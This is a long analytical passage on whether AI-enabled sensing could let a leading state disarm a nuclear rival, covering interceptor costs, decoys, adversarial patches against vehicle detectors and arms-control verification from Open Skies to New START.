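Pimpale thinks cheap engineering would matter more than any single discovery. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors can't keep up. If AI brings the interceptor down to $100,000 while the lagging state's missile still costs $1 million, the leader can offset every missile its rival adds for a tenth of what the missile costs. The same savings would pay for satellites and drones.

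The example assumes that AI cuts the cost of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. He forecasts only a tenfold cut, to $1 million, which is the price of the missile. He gives each current American interceptor a 55% chance of success, so the attacker would need four to stop a missile 96% of the time, if their failures are independent. The attacker would then spend $4 million to stop one $1 million missile. A leader with a much larger economy might be willing to pay that.

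A tenfold saving is itself ambitious. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development took 28 to 48% of their spending and administration 21 to 22%, which leaves 31 to 51% for making and operating the products. If AI eliminated all research and administration costs, the total would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale argues that some of it could, because the price of bought components also includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But welding, materials, fuel and launches would also have to become much cheaper, and he says his forecast does not require progress in robotics.

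He suggests a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in space to shoot down missiles that survive the first strike. At $1 million each it would cost $100 billion, and if each lasted five years, the leader would have to replace 20,000 a year. A superpower could afford this if the price estimate is accurate. The United States now has 44 long-range interceptors on the ground. Firing four at each of 11 incoming missiles would use all 44 and give it a 63% chance of stopping every missile.

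Even a leader that spent heavily would have to destroy the submarines, the missile trucks and the silos, and prevent a launch on warning, all at once. If it had an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each of these four tasks, it would succeed at all of them 66% of the time. In the remaining cases, its interceptors would have to stop the remaining warheads, and one surviving submarine can carry dozens. Spending on interceptors is therefore probably the most useful part of Pimpale's plan, because a good defence could make up for a failure at any of the other tasks.

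Building all this would also take years, and the rival could watch much of it. Pimpale says the first satellite of a planned American radar constellation will launch in 2028. O'Connor reports that Boeing's Orca, a very large underwater drone for the US Navy, is about five years late. Jones said the United States had no major operational programme for large underwater drones, though he thought that could change quickly. A fast AI advance might shorten design work from years to weeks, but it would shorten sea trials, factory construction and thousands of launches by much less, at least until robots could do more of the physical work.

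During those years the lagging state could add missiles, as China has done. Pimpale agrees that this would work in the short term, but he expects the leader to win in the end because defeating each added missile would cost less than adding it. If he is right about costs, the most dangerous period would come shortly before the leader finished, when the lagging state could see that its additions were no longer keeping up.

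### Whether a leader would believe the map

Even with all this equipment, a president would have to decide whether to believe what it showed. The leading state could not rehearse the strike, as Rodriguez notes in a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, but it could test parts of the AI's map. If the AI reported a truck under a bridge, a drone or an agent could check. The most important test is whether the AI can locate every weapon at the same moment after the rival has gone on full alert. To be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in a hundred attempts, the leading state would need about 300 such tests without a failure, but China had put its entire nuclear force on alert only once by the time Wu wrote.

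Leaders might trust AI too readily, according to an essay from the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research centre. The essay cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in September 1983 dismissed a satellite warning of American missiles as false. Petrov understood how the satellites worked and could fail, but an official who receives an AI assessment that a launch is "94 percent probable" may be unable to reconstruct the reasoning. The precise number can also make the assessment seem more certain than the evidence justifies.

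AI Frontiers argues the opposite, that elected leaders trust their own judgement far too much to defer to a machine on nuclear war. It adds that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". But its argument is about letting AI decide whether to launch. A president who would never allow that might still accept a map of enemy missiles from a trusted general without asking how much of it came from AI.

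*Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests that experience may reduce excessive trust in an AI system because people learn where it makes mistakes. This works for routine tasks with frequent feedback. Analysts who compare thousands of the AI's reports with later photographs would learn when it confuses a missile truck with a timber lorry, but they would have no comparable experience to teach them how often it wrongly reports finding an entire arsenal.

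A small exaggeration could change the decision. With the earlier figures of 1,000 for the damage from retaliation and 10 for the cost of the strike, a 94% chance of complete success justifies an attack if the prize is worth more than about 75. If the true chance is 80%, the prize has to be worth more than about 260. A president who valued the island at 100 would therefore attack if given the 94% estimate but not if given the 80% one, and the AI's peacetime record might fit both estimates equally well.

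## Decoys, concealment and deception against AI-enabled sensing

A lagging state can make the leader's information about the location of its forces less reliable, often for far less money than the leader spent collecting it. It can hide its launchers, place decoys around them, corrupt the data that the leader's sensors and software record, or mislead the leader's analysts about its own intentions.

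Software can't recognise an object that no sensor has recorded, so hiding something from sensors also hides it from AI. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could cover its roads with netting. Winter-Levy suggested making mobile launchers drive faster. Driving 20% faster would increase the area an attacker has to cover by 44%.

Decoys use up the attacker's weapons and attention even if they work only some of the time. On land, they may be vehicles that look and move like launchers. At sea, a state can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

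A subtler method is to corrupt the data that AI systems analyse or learn from. A pattern on a roof can make a program misread a clear photograph, and false data can make a program unreliable if it is introduced during training. Winter-Levy gives the example of a state that expects the United States to watch one of its missile tests. The state could add disturbances to the test so that missile defence software trained on the recordings learns the wrong signs, and the United States might not find out until a real warhead arrived.

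Deception about intentions can succeed even when the sensors work. In June 1967, Egyptian radar operators saw Israeli aircraft but took them for the usual morning flight.

### Four hundred decoys

Suppose the lagging state has 100 launchers and places 400 decoys among them. The leader's AI flags 90% of the launchers and 20% of the decoys. The leader's target list then has 170 entries, 80 of which are decoys, and omits ten real launchers. At two warheads per target, the leader would fire 340 warheads, waste 160 of them on decoys, and still face retaliation from the ten launchers it missed.

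The leader can adjust how much evidence the AI needs before it flags an object, or it can build a better sensor.

| The leader's choice | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Launchers missed | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 90 | 80 | 10 | 340 |
| Same sensor, stricter test | 70 | 20 | 30 | 180 |
| Same sensor, looser test | 99 | 240 | 1 | 678 |
| Better sensor | 99 | 20 | 1 | 238 |
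| Attack every object | 100 | 400 | 0 | 1,000 |

With the same sensor, the leader can miss fewer launchers only by wasting more warheads. With the better sensor, it uses 440 fewer warheads than with the looser test, but it still misses one launcher on average.

Telling real trucks from decoys more reliably also takes time, so the leader may be more certain that a truck is real but less certain where it is. If a drone's second look at each object doubles the time between the sighting and the warhead's arrival from 15 minutes to 30, a moving truck could be anywhere in an area four times as large.

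The lagging state can respond by building more decoys. The better sensor flags only 5% of them as real targets, so 1,600 decoys would give the leader 80 false targets again. If each decoy costs $50,000, the extra 1,200 cost $60 million. But a sensor that good may force the lagging state to build better decoys, with warm engines, radio traffic and crews. At $1 million each, those 1,200 would cost $1.2 billion. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports that General David Allvin, then the US Air Force chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would be a waste of money against advanced algorithms. He said a decoy also has to imitate the real aircraft's signature and "pattern of life".

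The leader also has to guess its AI's error rates. It can measure them on decoys it has already identified, but the lagging state may keep better ones in storage until a crisis. If the AI mistakes 60% of these for real targets instead of 20%, the leader's list will have 330 targets in the crisis instead of 170.

### Claimed and confirmed kills

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from trucks that hid by day and launched mostly at night. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of these launchers, and special forces claimed roughly 20 more. By most estimates, Iraq had no more than about three dozen, and the US Air Force's post-war survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Aircrews saw the flash of a launch 42 times but saw well enough to attack only eight times.

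Decoys were one reason for the false claims. United Nations inspectors later said they could not tell some of them from real launchers from more than about 25 yards away. Aircrews also bombed fuel lorries and other vehicles that resembled launchers. The hunt still had some value, because launcher crews that have to keep hiding fire less often. Iraq's rate of fire fell from about five missiles a day in the first ten days to little more than one a day afterwards.

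NATO had similar trouble in Kosovo in 1999, when its aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days, mostly from above 15,000 feet. Yugoslav troops made fake guns out of logs and old truck wheels, and protected one bridge by building a copy of it from plastic sheeting a few hundred yards away. The Pentagon claimed 120 destroyed tanks that June, and NATO reduced the figure to 93 in September. Newsweek reported in May 2000 that a US Air Force team searching on the ground had found only 14 wrecked tanks, and evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO counted as confirmed. NATO replied that the Yugoslav army had towed wrecks away before the investigators arrived, so the true number of destroyed tanks is probably between 14 and 93. Pilots also miss, and two crews may report the same tank, so decoys explain only part of the difference.

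Both sides have used decoys in Ukraine. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russia's defence minister claimed that month that Russian forces had destroyed six real launchers, while American officials said Ukraine had lost none. The first loss that outsiders could confirm from video came in March 2024.

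| Target | Attacker's claim | Independent or later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi Scud launchers, 1991 | About 100 | No proven kill from the air |
| Yugoslav tanks, 1999 | 120, later 93 | 14 wrecks found |
| HIMARS launchers, August 2022 | 6 | None, according to American officials |
| Russian aircraft, June 2025 | 41 hit | About 20 hit and 10 destroyed, by an American estimate |

People made most of these mistakes, often with poor sensors, and an AI trained on many pictures of wooden launchers might have avoided some of them. But the leading state would have the same difficulty checking what it had hit during a nuclear strike. A burning decoy can look like a burning launcher from above, and the leader might believe its strike had succeeded until the lagging state launched its surviving missiles.

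### Tyres on bombers

In the autumn of 2023, satellite photographs showed Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels air base with tyres on their wings and bodies. Militarnyi's *Russians draw Tu-95MS strategic bombers at Engels air base* reports that Russia also painted two bomber silhouettes on the parking area, near a real bomber covered in tyres. Ukraine had repeatedly attacked the base with drones and was acquiring cruise missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored pictures.

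Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that putting tyres on an aircraft's wings makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the aircraft. The War Zone took this as confirmation that Russia was using tyres for that purpose. But Moore gave no test results, and an earlier War Zone article, *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, said nobody knew how well the method worked.

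Journalists could pick out the bombers in commercial satellite photographs despite the tyres on their wings, so the tyres could protect an aircraft only from a missile or program that had to recognise it without human help. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones that it had smuggled into Russia. Some of the bombers had tyres on their wings, but these gave little protection because operators steered many of the drones by video. Human review can counter this kind of camouflage, but it brings back the delay that AI was supposed to remove.

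The leader may also be able to respond by retraining its model. Moore wanted military users to be able to label pictures of the new camouflage and retrain a model themselves. She said that if this takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Even if it took one day, a state that saved a new pattern for a three-day crisis would confuse the leader for a third of the crisis. The leader also has to discover that it has been missing something before it can retrain.

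### Printed patterns on vehicles

Researchers have tried to defeat aerial recognition programs more systematically, using patterns designed by a computer. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed sheets of such patterns on three real cars, filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. They adjusted the pattern to minimise the confidence score that the detector gave each possible vehicle.

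In simulation, strips laid around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86%, while a sheet on the roof cut it by 73%. Outdoors, the roof sheet usually did better. On a side street it cut confidence by 66% to 80%, while the strips cut it by 57% in one test and 25% in another. The sheet moved with the car and stayed visible, whereas small errors in placing the strips could spoil their effect. Results in a car park were more mixed, with the roof sheet cutting confidence by 25% to 79%.

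These are substantial reductions, but a lower score does not always stop the detector from reporting a vehicle. The detector was also an older model, YOLOv3, and the researchers knew exactly how it worked. A lagging state usually would not know this about the leader's AI. In simulation, even a random pattern on the roof cut a standard measure of accuracy from 56% to 20%, while the designed pattern cut it to 6%. The outdoor tests compared the printed sheets only with bare cars, so they do not separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering the roof.

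Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, included such controls and got weaker results. They designed patterns using only colours that their printer could reproduce, and tested them on simulated pickups and a box truck. Against four programs that draw boxes around vehicles, the patterns' success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary decal of the same size. Some patterns did much better against programs that mark which pixels belong to a vehicle, but their success depended heavily on the viewpoint. For one such program, the success rate fell from 29% when the camera was almost directly overhead to zero at angles beyond 60 degrees. For nearly overhead views, it fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

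Shrestha and colleagues then put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 13%, slightly above the 12% that the simulation had predicted. The researchers warn against applying this limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

One simulation suggests why these patterns work less well when the viewpoint changes. A pattern designed for a single image made the program miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. In the same set of images, a printable pattern that had to work for every vehicle, height and angle made it miss only 3%. A missile truck under repeated observation needs the second kind of pattern.

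A decal's details are harder to preserve in satellite images. At 30 cm per pixel, about the best resolution commercial satellites offer, a two-metre decal covers only about 44 pixels, compared with almost 1,300 at the simulation's resolution of about 5.6 cm per pixel. A missile truck 16 metres long and three metres wide could carry a larger pattern, but even one covering the whole roof would fill only about 530 pixels in the satellite image.

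Both studies used ordinary colour images. Neither tested a printed pattern against a model retrained to recognise it, or against infrared cameras or radar. A printed pattern need not change the heat or radar echo that those sensors detect. The experiments therefore show a weakness in some recognition programs, but they are poor evidence that a printed sheet could hide a missile launcher from a leading state.

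Using several sensors does not remove the leader's trade-off between missing launchers and targeting decoys, though. Suppose the leader could correctly identify 95% of 100 launchers from a photograph, a radar image or an infrared image alone, but would mistake half of 400 decoys for launchers each time. If the errors are independent and the leader targets only objects identified as launchers in all three images, it targets about 50 decoys and misses about 14 launchers. If it accepts any two, it misses only about one launcher but targets about 200 decoys.

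### Geist's case for the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may make deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think a race towards superintelligent AI could open windows for a disarming preventive strike. Geist expects AI to produce "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz's (2025) review of his book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes as systems that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. A lagging state might use one to fake a convincing radio conversation between launcher crews in a forest that is actually empty.

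In *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), the security scholar Herbert Lin gives two reasons, beyond the weakness of present sensors, why more sensors might not help. Information may be false, so an analyst needs some theory of which reports to ignore, and more data can't fully settle which theory is right because some of that data may be false too. An enemy who knows the analyst's theory can also design its decoys to fit it.

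The other reason is that working out which objects are real can take too much computation to finish in time. If sensors detect sixty objects, each either real or false, more than a billion billion combinations are possible, and every further object doubles that number. If the evidence on each object is separate, the AI needs only sixty judgements. But if one report is credible only when another is false, and that one depends on a third, the AI may have to consider a huge number of combinations before the trucks move again. More sensors can rule out some combinations and still make the calculation longer.

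Lin points out that this difficulty applies to the worst case, and the problem may be much easier on a real battlefield. Faster methods can also find an answer close to the best one. That may be good enough to destroy most of an enemy's tanks, but not to disarm a nuclear state.

Lin finds Geist's point about countermeasures vitally important. The hider knows its own equipment better than the attacker does, and can test decoys in simulations before using them, so AI may be most useful to the hider. Earlier, when radar exposed bombers, air forces adapted by flying lower, jamming the radar and dropping clouds of metal strips that produced false echoes.

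These advantages are smaller if the leader's AI is much better. The lagging state would test its decoys against its own software, and a decoy that fooled that software might not fool the leader's. The leader could train its AI on millions of simulated disguises before the lagging state had built any of them. It could also track which trucks receive fuel, guards and visits from warhead technicians, a pattern that is hard to fake for months. And it could design decoys for its own forces, making those forces even harder for the lagging state to see and the transparency more one-sided.

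Which side gains may therefore depend on whether detection or concealment improves faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a similar race between detecting and concealing secret nuclear weapons programmes. In the model, detection starts at 50 points and concealment at 20. AI then improves concealment quickly until progress levels off, while detection improves in occasional jumps, often after a crisis reveals a failure. The lead in detection can shrink or reverse, and forecasts become less certain.

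The scores are illustrative, so the model can't show who is ahead. Detection improves slowly in the model partly because inspection agencies face tight budgets and objections from governments. A leading state's intelligence services would face fewer of these obstacles and would have better AI than the state they were watching. If their detection improved faster than that state's concealment, detection would pull further ahead in the same model.

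Geist's case is strongest against the claim that enough data will eventually make everything visible. In 1996 Ronald Fogelman, the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period has ended, yet Iran's missile crews kept firing through two wars. But this record does not prove that the hider will win against a much more capable AI, and it is weak evidence about a small country with few roads and few launchers.

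### Doubt and false confidence in a crisis

Deception can keep the peace only if it makes the leader doubt its own map of the lagging state's arsenal. With the earlier figures for retaliation and for the leader's losses from the strike itself, a leader that is 90% sure of destroying the whole arsenal will attack for a prize worth more than about 122. If it then learns that the lagging state has excellent decoys, and concludes that there is an even chance its map is wrong, it will attack only for a prize worth more than about 1,240.

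Suppose instead that the decoys are so good that the leader never suspects them. It counts 100 launchers, knows from a spy that the lagging state has 100, and believes that it has found them all. In fact, 30 of those it counted are decoys, and 30 real launchers are hidden in tunnels. The leader attacks for an island worth 200 and then faces retaliation from the 30 hidden launchers. The deception concealed these launchers perfectly, but they did not deter the attack because the leader did not know it had missed them.

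A lagging state therefore has reason to let the leader know that it uses decoys, while hiding which objects are fake. For example, it might let a satellite photograph a decoy factory. The United States did something similar in the 1980s, when it let Moscow learn that stealth aircraft worked but did not reveal how. But the leader will then start collecting pictures of the decoys and training its AI to recognise them.

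The lagging state faces a similar problem in deciding when to deploy its decoys. If it keeps them in warehouses until a crisis, the leader has no chance to study them beforehand, but 400 extra vehicles leaving their bases may look like preparation for an attack. If it drives them around every week in peacetime, their movement causes less alarm, but the leader has years to learn how they differ from real launchers.

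Decoys might also reassure the lagging state. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states confident in their second-strike capability seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of machine-speed escalation. A government that trusted its decoys would have less reason to automate its launch decisions or fire early. But, as with other kinds of concealment, it could not be sure its decoys still worked.

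Some countermeasures would raise the danger even if they protected the launchers. Lalwani suggests that a state could attack satellites in a crisis to open gaps in coverage, but she calls this provocative, and the leading state might take it for the start of a war. False radio signals that make one launcher look like ten may leave the leading state unsure where to aim, but they may also make it think that ten crews are preparing to fire.

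## Open Skies and other agreements on mutual transparency

Under mutual transparency, two states agree to let each other watch, by the same rules and to a comparable degree, rather than hiding their launchers to keep the other uncertain. President Eisenhower proposed such an arrangement to the Soviet Union in 1955, but Moscow refused. Over the next four decades, Moscow accepted satellite monitoring, then American inspectors, and finally observation flights like those it had rejected in 1955.

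### Eisenhower's offer

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990) traces the proposal to a panel of experts who met at a marine base in Virginia. They believed that the United States was ahead in most military fields but might lose its lead within five years. They wanted an offer that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If it wasn't, Washington could begin a large arms programme to stay ahead.

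Nikita Khrushchev turned the offer down at the buffet that evening. The American ambassador's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) describes Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only help intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. Eisenhower reminded Marshal Georgy Zhukov how much he would have valued good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

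Khrushchev's son Sergei gives a more revealing reason in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. He writes that the Soviet secret was that "they had nothing to hide", and that his father feared the West might be tempted to launch a nuclear strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Sergei was defending his father many years later, but the small missile force that American satellites found in 1961 fits his account.

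The same rules would also have revealed more about the Soviet Union than about the United States. Suppose each country had 100 important bases, and that Moscow already knew of 80 American ones from newspapers and budget hearings, while Washington knew of only 20 Soviet ones. If the flights brought both totals to 95, Washington would learn of 75 more bases and Moscow of 15 more.

American officials expected the same knowledge to be reassuring. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, said the plan would reduce fear because states would know where potential enemy forces were. An attacker planning a disarming strike needs the same information. Some Americans were nervous too. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their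 "peaceful" flights.

In public, Moscow objected that the plan contained no disarmament and left out American bases in other countries. According to a chronology published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, the United States offered in October 1955 to include those bases, but Moscow still refused. Boulden reports that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was willing to accept aerial photography only in the last stage of a disarmament agreement. By then, disarmament would have reduced the American advantage that the photographs could reveal.

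### The treaty of 1992

President George H. W. Bush revived the Open Skies idea in 1989. NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, and it came into force in January 2002. Its preamble calls for observation "on the basis of equity and effectiveness" (copy held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

Each member had to accept a quota of flights every year, and could make up to that many itself. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. The treaty annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists quotas of 12 each for Turkey and Ukraine, 6 for Romania and 2 for Portugal. At first, members had to accept only three-quarters of these numbers. No country could use more than half of another's quota. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of Spain, which had to accept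 four flights a year, but no more than two from any one state.

The observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice of a mission. It flew in its own unarmed aircraft, which the host inspected along with the cameras, unless the host insisted on supplying the aircraft. The observers then submitted a flight plan that could cover any part of the country, and the host could change it only for safety. Host officials flew on board. The observers had to finish within 96 hours of arriving, and any other member could buy copies of their pictures for the cost of reproduction.

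Open Skies cameras had a maximum resolution of 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Commercial satellite pictures are more detailed, at 25 centimetres, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Members flew 67 missions in the first year and more than 1,500 by 2020. The United States flew over Russia nearly 200 times and Russia flew over the United States about 70 times, largely because American allies used much of Russia's remaining quota and Russia made many of its own flights over Europe.

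Most disputes under the Open Skies Treaty were about places a host did not want others to see. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and refused flights near two breakaway regions of Georgia. In September 2019 it denied the United States and Canada a flight over a large military exercise. Russia complained that Turkey had blocked a flight near the Syrian border in 2016. President Trump cited Russian violations when he announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left that November.

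Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of its territory to the United States. Without such a guarantee, the United States could have kept seeing Russian territory through its allies while barring Russian flights over its own. Russia was not satisfied with the members' answers and left in December 2021. Thirty-two states remain in the treaty.

It is hard to show that Open Skies flights prevented a war. American satellites could already photograph most of what the flights did, so the flights mainly benefited countries without good satellites. Observation can reassure a state only when its fear of attack is mistaken. Russia invaded Ukraine even though commercial satellites had photographed its forces massing around the country in the winter of 2021–22 and American officials had publicly warned of an invasion.

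### Agreed flights and imposed ones

The United States flew U-2s over the Soviet Union without permission, and the Soviet response shows why consent matters. Sergei Khrushchev writes that during the first flights his father worried most that the plane might carry an atomic bomb, until an aircraft designer explained that it was too light. On 1 May 1960, air-defence commanders ordered a pilot in an unarmed fighter to ram a U-2, then fired 14 missiles. The first missile brought the U-2 down, and a later one killed a Soviet pilot whose identification equipment still used April's code. Under the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, the host country knew the route, had inspected the aircraft and had its own officers on board.

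Reciprocity discourages each side from abusing its observation flights, since a state that does so may lose them. It also lets a government that fears an attack check the other side's forces itself. The government of an exposed lagging state cannot check whether the leading state's bombers are still on the ground, so it cannot judge the leading state's intentions from seeing a drone above its own launchers.

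The limit on resolution protects the details of equipment, but the cameras could still recognise a missile truck because it is larger than a tank. Delay protects mobile launchers more than the resolution limit does. A truck driving at 40 km an hour could be 960 km away from where a day-old photograph shows it. By the earlier formula, an attacker would need about 100,000 warheads to be sure of hitting it, compared with 11 if the sighting were 15 minutes old. The 72 hours' notice also gives crews time to move before the aircraft arrives. Delay does not protect a silo, which is one reason the same flight could be more alarming to a state that relied on silos than to one that relied on trucks.

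Sharing pictures lets the observed state see what others have learned about it. If the lagging state can examine every picture from a flight, it has less reason to imagine that the observers found more than they did, and feels less pressure to fire early. A leading state that tracks launchers secretly cannot offer this reassurance without revealing its sensors. Even members of the Open Skies Treaty could not offer it fully, because the United States and Russia also kept watching each other by satellite.

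### Satellites and inspectors

At the United Nations in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union demanded a ban on spying from space. It dropped the demand in 1963, after it had begun flying its own photographic satellites. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Both agreements let each side check the other with "national technical means", mainly satellites, and prohibited interference with those satellites and deliberate concealment that would prevent verification. By then the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, so photographs no longer exposed the weakness that had worried Khrushchev.

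Acceptance of satellite reconnaissance remained partly unspoken. A declassified American paper, apparently from 1976 and released by the National Reconnaissance Office, predicted that Moscow would oppose an openly declared "Open Skies" policy for satellites because Soviet society depended on secrecy.

| Agreement | How the two sides observed each other | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 agreements | Their own satellites | The interim agreement expired in 1977, and the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 |
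| INF Treaty, 1987 | Satellites and inspectors | Ended in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | Satellites, inspectors and displays of weapons in the open | Expired in 2009 |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Observation flights | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| New START, 2010 | Satellites, inspectors and regular data exchanges | Expired in February 2026 |

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year on their missiles, launchers and bombers, including their bases and the unique number on each weapon. They also notified each other when weapons moved between facilities or left service. Each could inspect the other 18 times a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

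Under the treaty, the United States knew how many launchers belonged to each Russian base, but Russia did not have to report where its missile trucks were while on patrol.

Inspectors also needed to see only a sample of the missiles. Suppose a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors examined ten missiles a year at random. They would have a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year, and a 96% chance within three years. But an attacker has to find nearly every missile at the same time. Monitoring can therefore be good enough to discourage cheating but far too limited to support a disarming strike.

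Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging most data. Russia said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no new limits or inspections have replaced it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association and campaigns for arms talks, writes that the Trump administration has since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia now rely on satellites and other intelligence, without the treaty's rule against interfering with each other's monitoring.

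### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in wooden cabins on lorries. One of the bases was Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine's security service said it had used 117 drones and planned the operation for 18 months. Some commentators claimed that New START had made Russia leave its bombers in the open, where satellites could count them.

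That claim is wrong. The treaty prohibited concealment that interfered with verification, but it expressly allowed shelters that protect weapons from the weather. The United States kept its B-2 bombers in hangars while the treaty was in force. The claim may come from confusion with the 1991 START treaty, which expired in 2009. Under START, either side could ask the other up to seven times a year to display bombers at a chosen base for a few hours. Russia had suspended New START more than two years before the attack, and many of the aircraft Ukraine hit were Tu-22M3s, which New START did not count.

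Russia had few hangars large enough for its bombers and had not built more, even though Ukraine had been attacking its air bases since 2022. Commercial satellite images were enough to show which bases held bombers. The attack is therefore poor evidence that arms control exposed Russia, but it may make governments less willing to display weapons.

It also gives some evidence about use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Russia lost part of its nuclear-capable bomber force and retaliated with conventional missiles and drones. But it still had its land-based missiles and submarines, which Ukraine had no means of destroying.

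### When monitoring reveals targets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough to show compliance but not so much that it threatens the monitored state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also learn how to find him, and American intelligence did use the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. Iran now makes a similar complaint about inspectors on its territory.

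The leader's formula can be used to estimate how much inspections could reveal without making a strike worthwhile. With the earlier figures for retaliation and the strike itself, and a disputed island worth 500, the leader gains by striking once its chance of destroying the whole arsenal exceeds about 67%. If its own sensors already give it a 30% chance, inspections could add about 37 percentage points before it reached that threshold. If its sensors give it 60%, inspections could add only about seven. A leader with better AI would therefore find it harder to persuade a rival to accept inspectors.

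If the leader already knows where every base is, however, inspectors who visit those bases reveal little new, and refusing them protects very little. The lagging state would need to know how much the leader already sees to judge whether refusing is worthwhile, and the leader has reason to keep this secret.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman doubts that new technology will remove the trade-off. Drones, small satellites and AI can help verify an agreement, but they can also collect military information that the agreement does not require. An AI system that can count launchers in a satellite image can usually record their positions too.

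More selective devices could help. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how INF Treaty inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. The inspections caused little disruption to the missile force. A similar device could reveal the answer to one agreed question about a weapon and discard all other data, as long as both sides trusted it. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI systems have no comparable physical signature that outside experts could measure to prove they are safe.

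### What a leader could offer

A leader could promise not to track the lagging state's deterrent, for example by keeping its attack submarines out of agreed patrol areas or limiting its number of radar satellites. The lagging state could count the satellites, but it could not see whether the leader's analysts had trained a new program to find missile trucks in old pictures. It would also find it hard to check that the submarines stayed out of the agreed areas, except near its own coast, where its seabed sensors work best.

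Limits on weapons would be easier to verify than limits on knowledge. In the earlier example, a ban on testing fast, low-trajectory missiles would help keep the number of warheads needed for each truck near 60 rather than 11, and radar could detect violations. A cap on missile defences would also make the lagging state more confident that its surviving missiles would get through.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think such treaties could cover foreseeable technologies. Unforeseen ones would be harder to cover, because proving that nobody is developing a new way to disarm a rival might require monitoring a country's whole research effort. They propose devices on AI chips that could check or restrict what the chips do without revealing everything else. The idea remains speculative, and a device that could recognise every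 dangerous research project would be very difficult to build.

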